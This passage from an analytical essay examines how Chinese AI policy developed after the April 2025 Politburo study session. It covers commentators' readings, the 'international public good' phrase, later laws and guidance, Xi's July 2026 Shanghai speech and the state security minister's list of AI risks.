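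Johnson's evidence from local government may even weaken his argument. The city of Beijing published measures on AGI in 2023, and Shanghai issued a notice naming several branches of AGI research on 21 April 2025, four days before the session. Chinese officials could evidently use the term freely, so it would be odd for Xi to endorse AGI only tacitly.

Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute takes a middle position. She thinks policymakers are "tacitly supportive" of AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms, and she rejects the idea that the party would ban it for fear of losing control. Her evidence is Xi's phrase "paradigm shift", which AI companies use for leaps in capability. An article in People's Daily that March had used it in several senses, from the limits of human wisdom to the upgrading of old industries. In the readout, though, the phrase refers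 to the change AI is supposed to bring to scientific research (科研范式变革), so it is weak evidence of policymakers' views on AGI.

ChinaTalk calls the session "a continuation of ambiguity" on AGI, which seems right. It reads the emphasis on applications as ruling out any single technological goal, but also notes that a government would need national planning of computing power and wider sharing of data to push towards general intelligence. The same measures would serve hospitals and factories, so they do not show whether the government is pursuing AGI.

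Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, objects to the whole framing. He argues that governments everywhere are responding to economic volatility, geopolitical shifts and environmental stress, and that China's AI policy is one case among many. His argument is a useful check on readings that treat everything in the sessions as part of a plan for supremacy. It explains the passage on chips less well, because the American-led export controls were aimed at China and most governments faced no comparable controls.

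### What is an "international public good"?

In economics, a public good is something, such as clean air, that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Singer believes that Xi took the term from international discussions of AI safety, and points to the 2024 Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. He thinks this shows that safety ideas developed abroad can gain acceptance in China.

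IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warns that people could lose control of advanced AI, with catastrophic results. It asks states to agree on emergency plans, require developers to prove that powerful models are safe before release, and fund research on how to check such claims. Bengio, Hinton and Yao attended the Venice meeting, as did Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who advises China's State Council. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account, the former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang says that many governments, "including China", had drawn on IDAIS statements for their policies. Zhang had an interest in saying this because he was one of the meeting's convenors.

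The term "global public good" was circulating in China before Venice. Xue was the lead drafter of a July 2024 report that called AI safety a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford paper published the month before the session, then used the term. The paper's co-authors include Singer and two members of Concordia AI.

ChinaTalk grants that Xi may have picked up the phrase this way but thinks he changed its meaning. For Xue and the Venice group, the public good is *safety*, because every country benefits when one country reduces the risk of a global catastrophe. In the readout, the public good is AI itself. Xi's sentence opens the paragraph on helping the Global South, which comes after the paragraph on risk. ChinaTalk suspects that Beijing wants common rules mainly so that Chinese AI can spread without a backlash.

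The author's second point is that Xi said "international" (国际), which Xinhua's English report mistranslated as "global" (which would be 全球). In the author's reading, a global good would belong to the whole world, while an international one is exchanged between particular countries, on terms such as "work with China on AI, you'll get a good deal". DeepSeek's freely downloadable models would be an example of what China has to offer.

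The first point is convincing and a serious problem for Singer, who quoted the phrase as "global public good". The second is less convincing. The readout uses "global" three times in the same paragraph, so "international" may well have been a deliberate choice. But the full phrase is an international public good that benefits *humanity*, which is hardly exclusive. A Chinese government plan of July 2026 also offered "global public scientific goods to the Global South", in the wording Costigan gives, so "global" can carry the same diplomatic meaning.

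Other readers also connect the paragraph with foreign policy. Bishop called it "a smart response" to the AI Diffusion Framework. Toner expected the theme to last, because the United States was retreating from international leadership and leaving China an opening.

Singer's broader claim, that safety-minded experts influenced Xi, has better support in the paragraph on risk. ChinaTalk compares Xi's "early warning" with a document that CnAISDA handed out in Paris, whose English version includes a call for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could threaten human existence. The resemblance is looser in the Chinese version, which includes a call for warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. A closer match is the risk monitoring and early-warning mechanism in China's 2021 ethics guidelines. Xue chaired the committee that issued them, and he has lectured at Politburo study sessions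 three times, most recently on emergency management in 2019. If he or his colleagues did shape what Xi said about risk, they could have done so through domestic channels rather than through Venice.

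## Did Chinese policy follow the April 2025 remarks?

Officials have since issued measures under every main heading of the 2025 readout, but most are plans and guidance. The binding rules deal mainly with familiar harms such as faked images, and work on some of these rules began before the Politburo met. Several later documents repeat the session's wording, which shows that their drafters had read the readout, but not that the session caused the measures.

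| Document | Begun before the session? | What it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling rules for AI-generated content (in force September 2025) | Yes, issued in March 2025 | Duties for companies |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | Partly; it builds on a 2023 initiative | Goals |
| "AI Plus" opinions (August 2025) | Partly; the slogan dates from 2024 | Goals, with targets for 2027 and 2030 |
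| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Yes, first version in 2024 | Voluntary guidance |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law (in force January 2026) | The revision yes, its AI article no | Tasks for the state; higher fines |
| Five-year plan for 2026–2030 | Part of a regular cycle | Goals |
| Supreme People's Court opinions on AI disputes (September 2026) | No sign of it | Liability rules for courts to apply |

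### Laws and rules

Xi had asked for faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards. That list soon became a stock phrase. The party's Central Committee used it in its October 2025 recommendations for the new five-year plan. Premier Li Qiang repeated it almost word for word in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

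The revised Cybersecurity Law has an article on AI. Regulators had been working on the revision since 2022, but legislators added the AI article only in October 2025, so the April 2025 session may have influenced it. The law scholar Zou (2026) quotes the text in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, a piece for the newspaper Guangming Daily. Under Article 20, the state supports research on theory and algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical rules, strengthens risk monitoring and supervision, and promotes the use of AI. Article 20 gives AI companies no new duties.

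The revision also raised the maximum fines to 10 million yuan for a network operator and 1 million yuan for the people directly responsible. These apply when an operator neglects its security duties with especially serious consequences. The duties concern network security in general, so an AI company has the same duties as any other operator.

The Supreme People's Court's opinions of 7 September 2026 will probably matter more to companies. Under them, judges should apply fault-based liability in most AI cases, considering how autonomous the system is and how transparent the technology is. Making and using a recognisable digital likeness of a person without consent violates that person's rights. A generative AI provider is liable if its system produces content that defames someone or invades their privacy and the provider does not act promptly after a complaint. Zou notes that courts still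 have to work out in real cases what "autonomous" and "transparent" mean.

None of this amounts to a general AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 had listed a draft AI law, but its 2025 plan, published less than three weeks after the study session, promised only to advance legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. In March 2025, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had published the third version of a model law, which included licences for high-risk uses and protection for whistleblowers. AI Safety in China pointed out that this was not a government draft. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was still asking for faster progress on specific laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight.

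Scott Singer's forecast of "imminent regulatory action" was only partly correct. Chinese authorities kept issuing rules, but within weeks of the session the government became less specific about the largest item, a general AI law.

### Monitoring, early warning and emergency response

The AI Plus opinions, which the State Council issued in August 2025, repeat Xi's call for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response but add very little to it. They set no threshold for a warning and put no agency in charge of the three systems, although the state planning commission coordinates the initiative as a whole. The risks they name are opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic discrimination. These are faults in products, so the text suggests companies monitoring their own systems more than the state monitoring for emergencies.

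In September 2025, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an update of a 2024 document. The new version added a principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. But the framework is guidance, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

In his September 2026 article, Chen called for an AI security supervision platform to strengthen monitoring and provide early warnings, which suggests that no such platform yet existed in the form he wanted. So nearly seventeen months after the session, the most specific part of Xi's paragraph on risk still seems to have been largely a plan.

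### Chips, software and wider use

The official texts are least informative about independent chips and software. The AI Plus opinions support work on AI chips and the software that runs on them. At its economic meeting on 30 July 2026, the Politburo promised basic research "long-term, stable support", according to the financial news outlet Yicai (2026). Six weeks later Chen again recommended more research on chips and software, and complained that other countries restricted access to advanced technology. These statements all express a goal that Xi had set by 2018 and don't measure China's progress towards it, so they can't show whether the 2025 session made any difference.

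The government has been much more specific about applications. Li Qiang launched "AI Plus" as a slogan in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024. The 2025 opinions turned it into a programme that aims for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach a usage rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) summarises the programme's six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. These include elderly care, disability services, city management and public safety. Xi listed most of these uses in 2018, but the 2025 readout omitted them. Their return within four months shows that the omission was not a decision to concentrate on industry.

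AI use in China has grown. By June 2026 more than 500 million people there had used AI products, according to Chen, and the country's models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. It is hard to tell how much of this growth is due to government policy, since popular chatbots would have spread without it.

The programme fits Kristy Loke's view that China hopes to win through adoption. But its first area covers scientific discovery and automated research and development, so the programme is not evidence against Chinese interest in frontier research.

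### International governance

In July 2025, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan, a non-binding appeal to other countries, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan repeats Xi's phrase about an international public good that benefits humanity, and includes a call for a safety framework "with broad consensus", another phrase from the readout.

At the same conference, Li Qiang proposed creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China was still building support for it in October 2026, when Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang met the advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school. Ding told the board's foreign executives and scholars, including its chairman, Tim Cook, that he welcomed their participation in developing the organisation (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026)).

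The 2026 conference produced two more action plans, one on cooperation and development and the other on ethics. The chair's statement supported grading AI by level of risk and writing standards faster. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on the conference, called these documents "international public goods", a term Xi had applied to AI itself in April 2025. Chinese state media evidently use the term loosely, so the commentators who debated its exact meaning may have expected too much precision.

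### Later study sessions

The Politburo does not appear to have held a third study session on AI. People's Daily Online's official list shows none up to April 2026. The sessions after April 2025 covered party discipline, religion, the online environment, future industries and disaster relief. The list ends before the twenty-sixth session, so a later session on AI is possible, though the twenty-seventh, on 30 July 2026, was about defence.

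The session on future industries, on 30 January 2026, came closest. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* gives the readout in Chinese and English, and the Chinese text never mentions AI by name. Many of its points also appeared in 2025, including the whole-nation system, basic research, core technologies, and tax and finance policy. On risk, Xi asked officials to find scientific ways to regulate the new industries, so that the state could leave them room and still manage them well. The readout does not mention early warning or emergency response.

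In the January text, Xi went back to calling companies the "main body" of innovation, which makes it harder to see the stronger word used in April 2025 as a lasting change. He also told officials at all levels to study frontier science, bringing back an instruction from the 2018 readout.

At the defence session, Xi called for more military use of unmanned and intelligent technology and for an "intelligentised" military system, according to the official readout. The readout of the April 2025 AI session had included nothing about military uses, so a readout on one subject can evidently omit much of what the leadership wants from AI.

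Li Qiang held a separate study session on AI for the State Council on 11 February 2026. He asked for large-scale commercial use and better coordination of data, computing power and electricity. Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which develops large language models, briefed the government's top officials, including Ding, who also sits on the Politburo. The choice of Zhou contrasts with the choice of lecturer less than a year earlier, in April 2025, which Helen Toner had read as a sign of no special interest in such models.

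### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) reported that it was his first appearance there in person. Chinese media published this speech in full, unlike his two Politburo speeches on AI.

Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) lists Xi's themes as openness, security, cultural diversity and global governance. Under security, he said AI must always remain under human control. He again asked for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, in the same order as in April 2025. He also said measures to prevent loss of control (失控) must keep pace with the technology, and that AI should be a "trustworthy tool" for humanity.

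The published readouts of the two Politburo sessions contain nothing so direct about losing control. But Xi was again using language that official bodies had already developed. The line on human control echoes the 2021 ethics guidelines, and the 2025 safety framework had already paired trustworthy use with preventing loss of control. By July 2026 the idea had moved from technical guidance into a speech by China's leader, which in itself gives officials more reason to take it seriously.

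In the same part of the speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. This was obviously aimed at the American-led restrictions on chips and Chinese companies. Ma points out that the speech came shortly after President Trump had accused China on national television of a huge theft of election data. Xi's paragraph on safety therefore argued for both human control of AI and access to technology.

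### How the minister of state security describes the risks

Inside China, officials apply the idea of national security to AI very broadly. A June 2026 People's Daily article, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, called AI a key variable in national security. It quoted Xi's 2018 sentence on guarding against potential risks and protecting "the people's interests and national security". The 2025 readout had dropped those words, but the party's main newspaper still treated them as current guidance.

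Chen Yixin has developed this view furthest. AI took up only one paragraph of his April 2025 essay. AI Safety in China reported that he called AI's development "explosive", accused advanced countries of maliciously blocking less advanced ones, and warned that AI could change civilisation, the global balance of power and the way societies are governed.

By September 2026 he had published a whole article on AI in a magazine run by the internet regulator. It opens with a quotation from Xi's April 2025 remarks and then repeats the 2018 line about winning the initiative in global technological competition. The news outlet Caixin (2026) highlighted his call to carry out the new five-year plan's provisions on national security.

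Chen listed six risks, which the financial site JRJ (2026) reproduced in Chinese:

- Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which he called a direct threat to China's political system and ideology.
- AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster. He named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage.
- Foreign spies can collect more data, and Chinese users leak it by putting sensitive material into foreign AI products.
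- Countries that lead in AI use export controls, technical standards and closed software to hold others back.
- Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions strain a legal system that can't keep up.
- AI is changing warfare, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

None of the six is mainly about people losing control of AI, which weakens AI Safety in China's suggestion that he was hinting at this worry in 2025. His list also fits poorly with Xi's complaint in Shanghai, since it treats almost everything about AI, from biased algorithms to trade restrictions, as a matter for the security ministry.

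Chen's article appeared on 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that AI's abilities were outpacing its safeguards. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that Beijing had dismissed American calls to slow down, but Chen's article does not explicitly reject them. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, noted that Chen did not mention the calls and that nothing suggested the timing was coordinated.

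Chen's recommendations still suggest that he did not want a slowdown. He agreed that the technology was moving faster than the law, but he wanted to speed up both lawmaking and work on chips and software. Amodei had also proposed coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies. This left out China, and Chen, a minister, already saw American technology controls as one of the six main risks of AI, so he had little reason to welcome the proposal.
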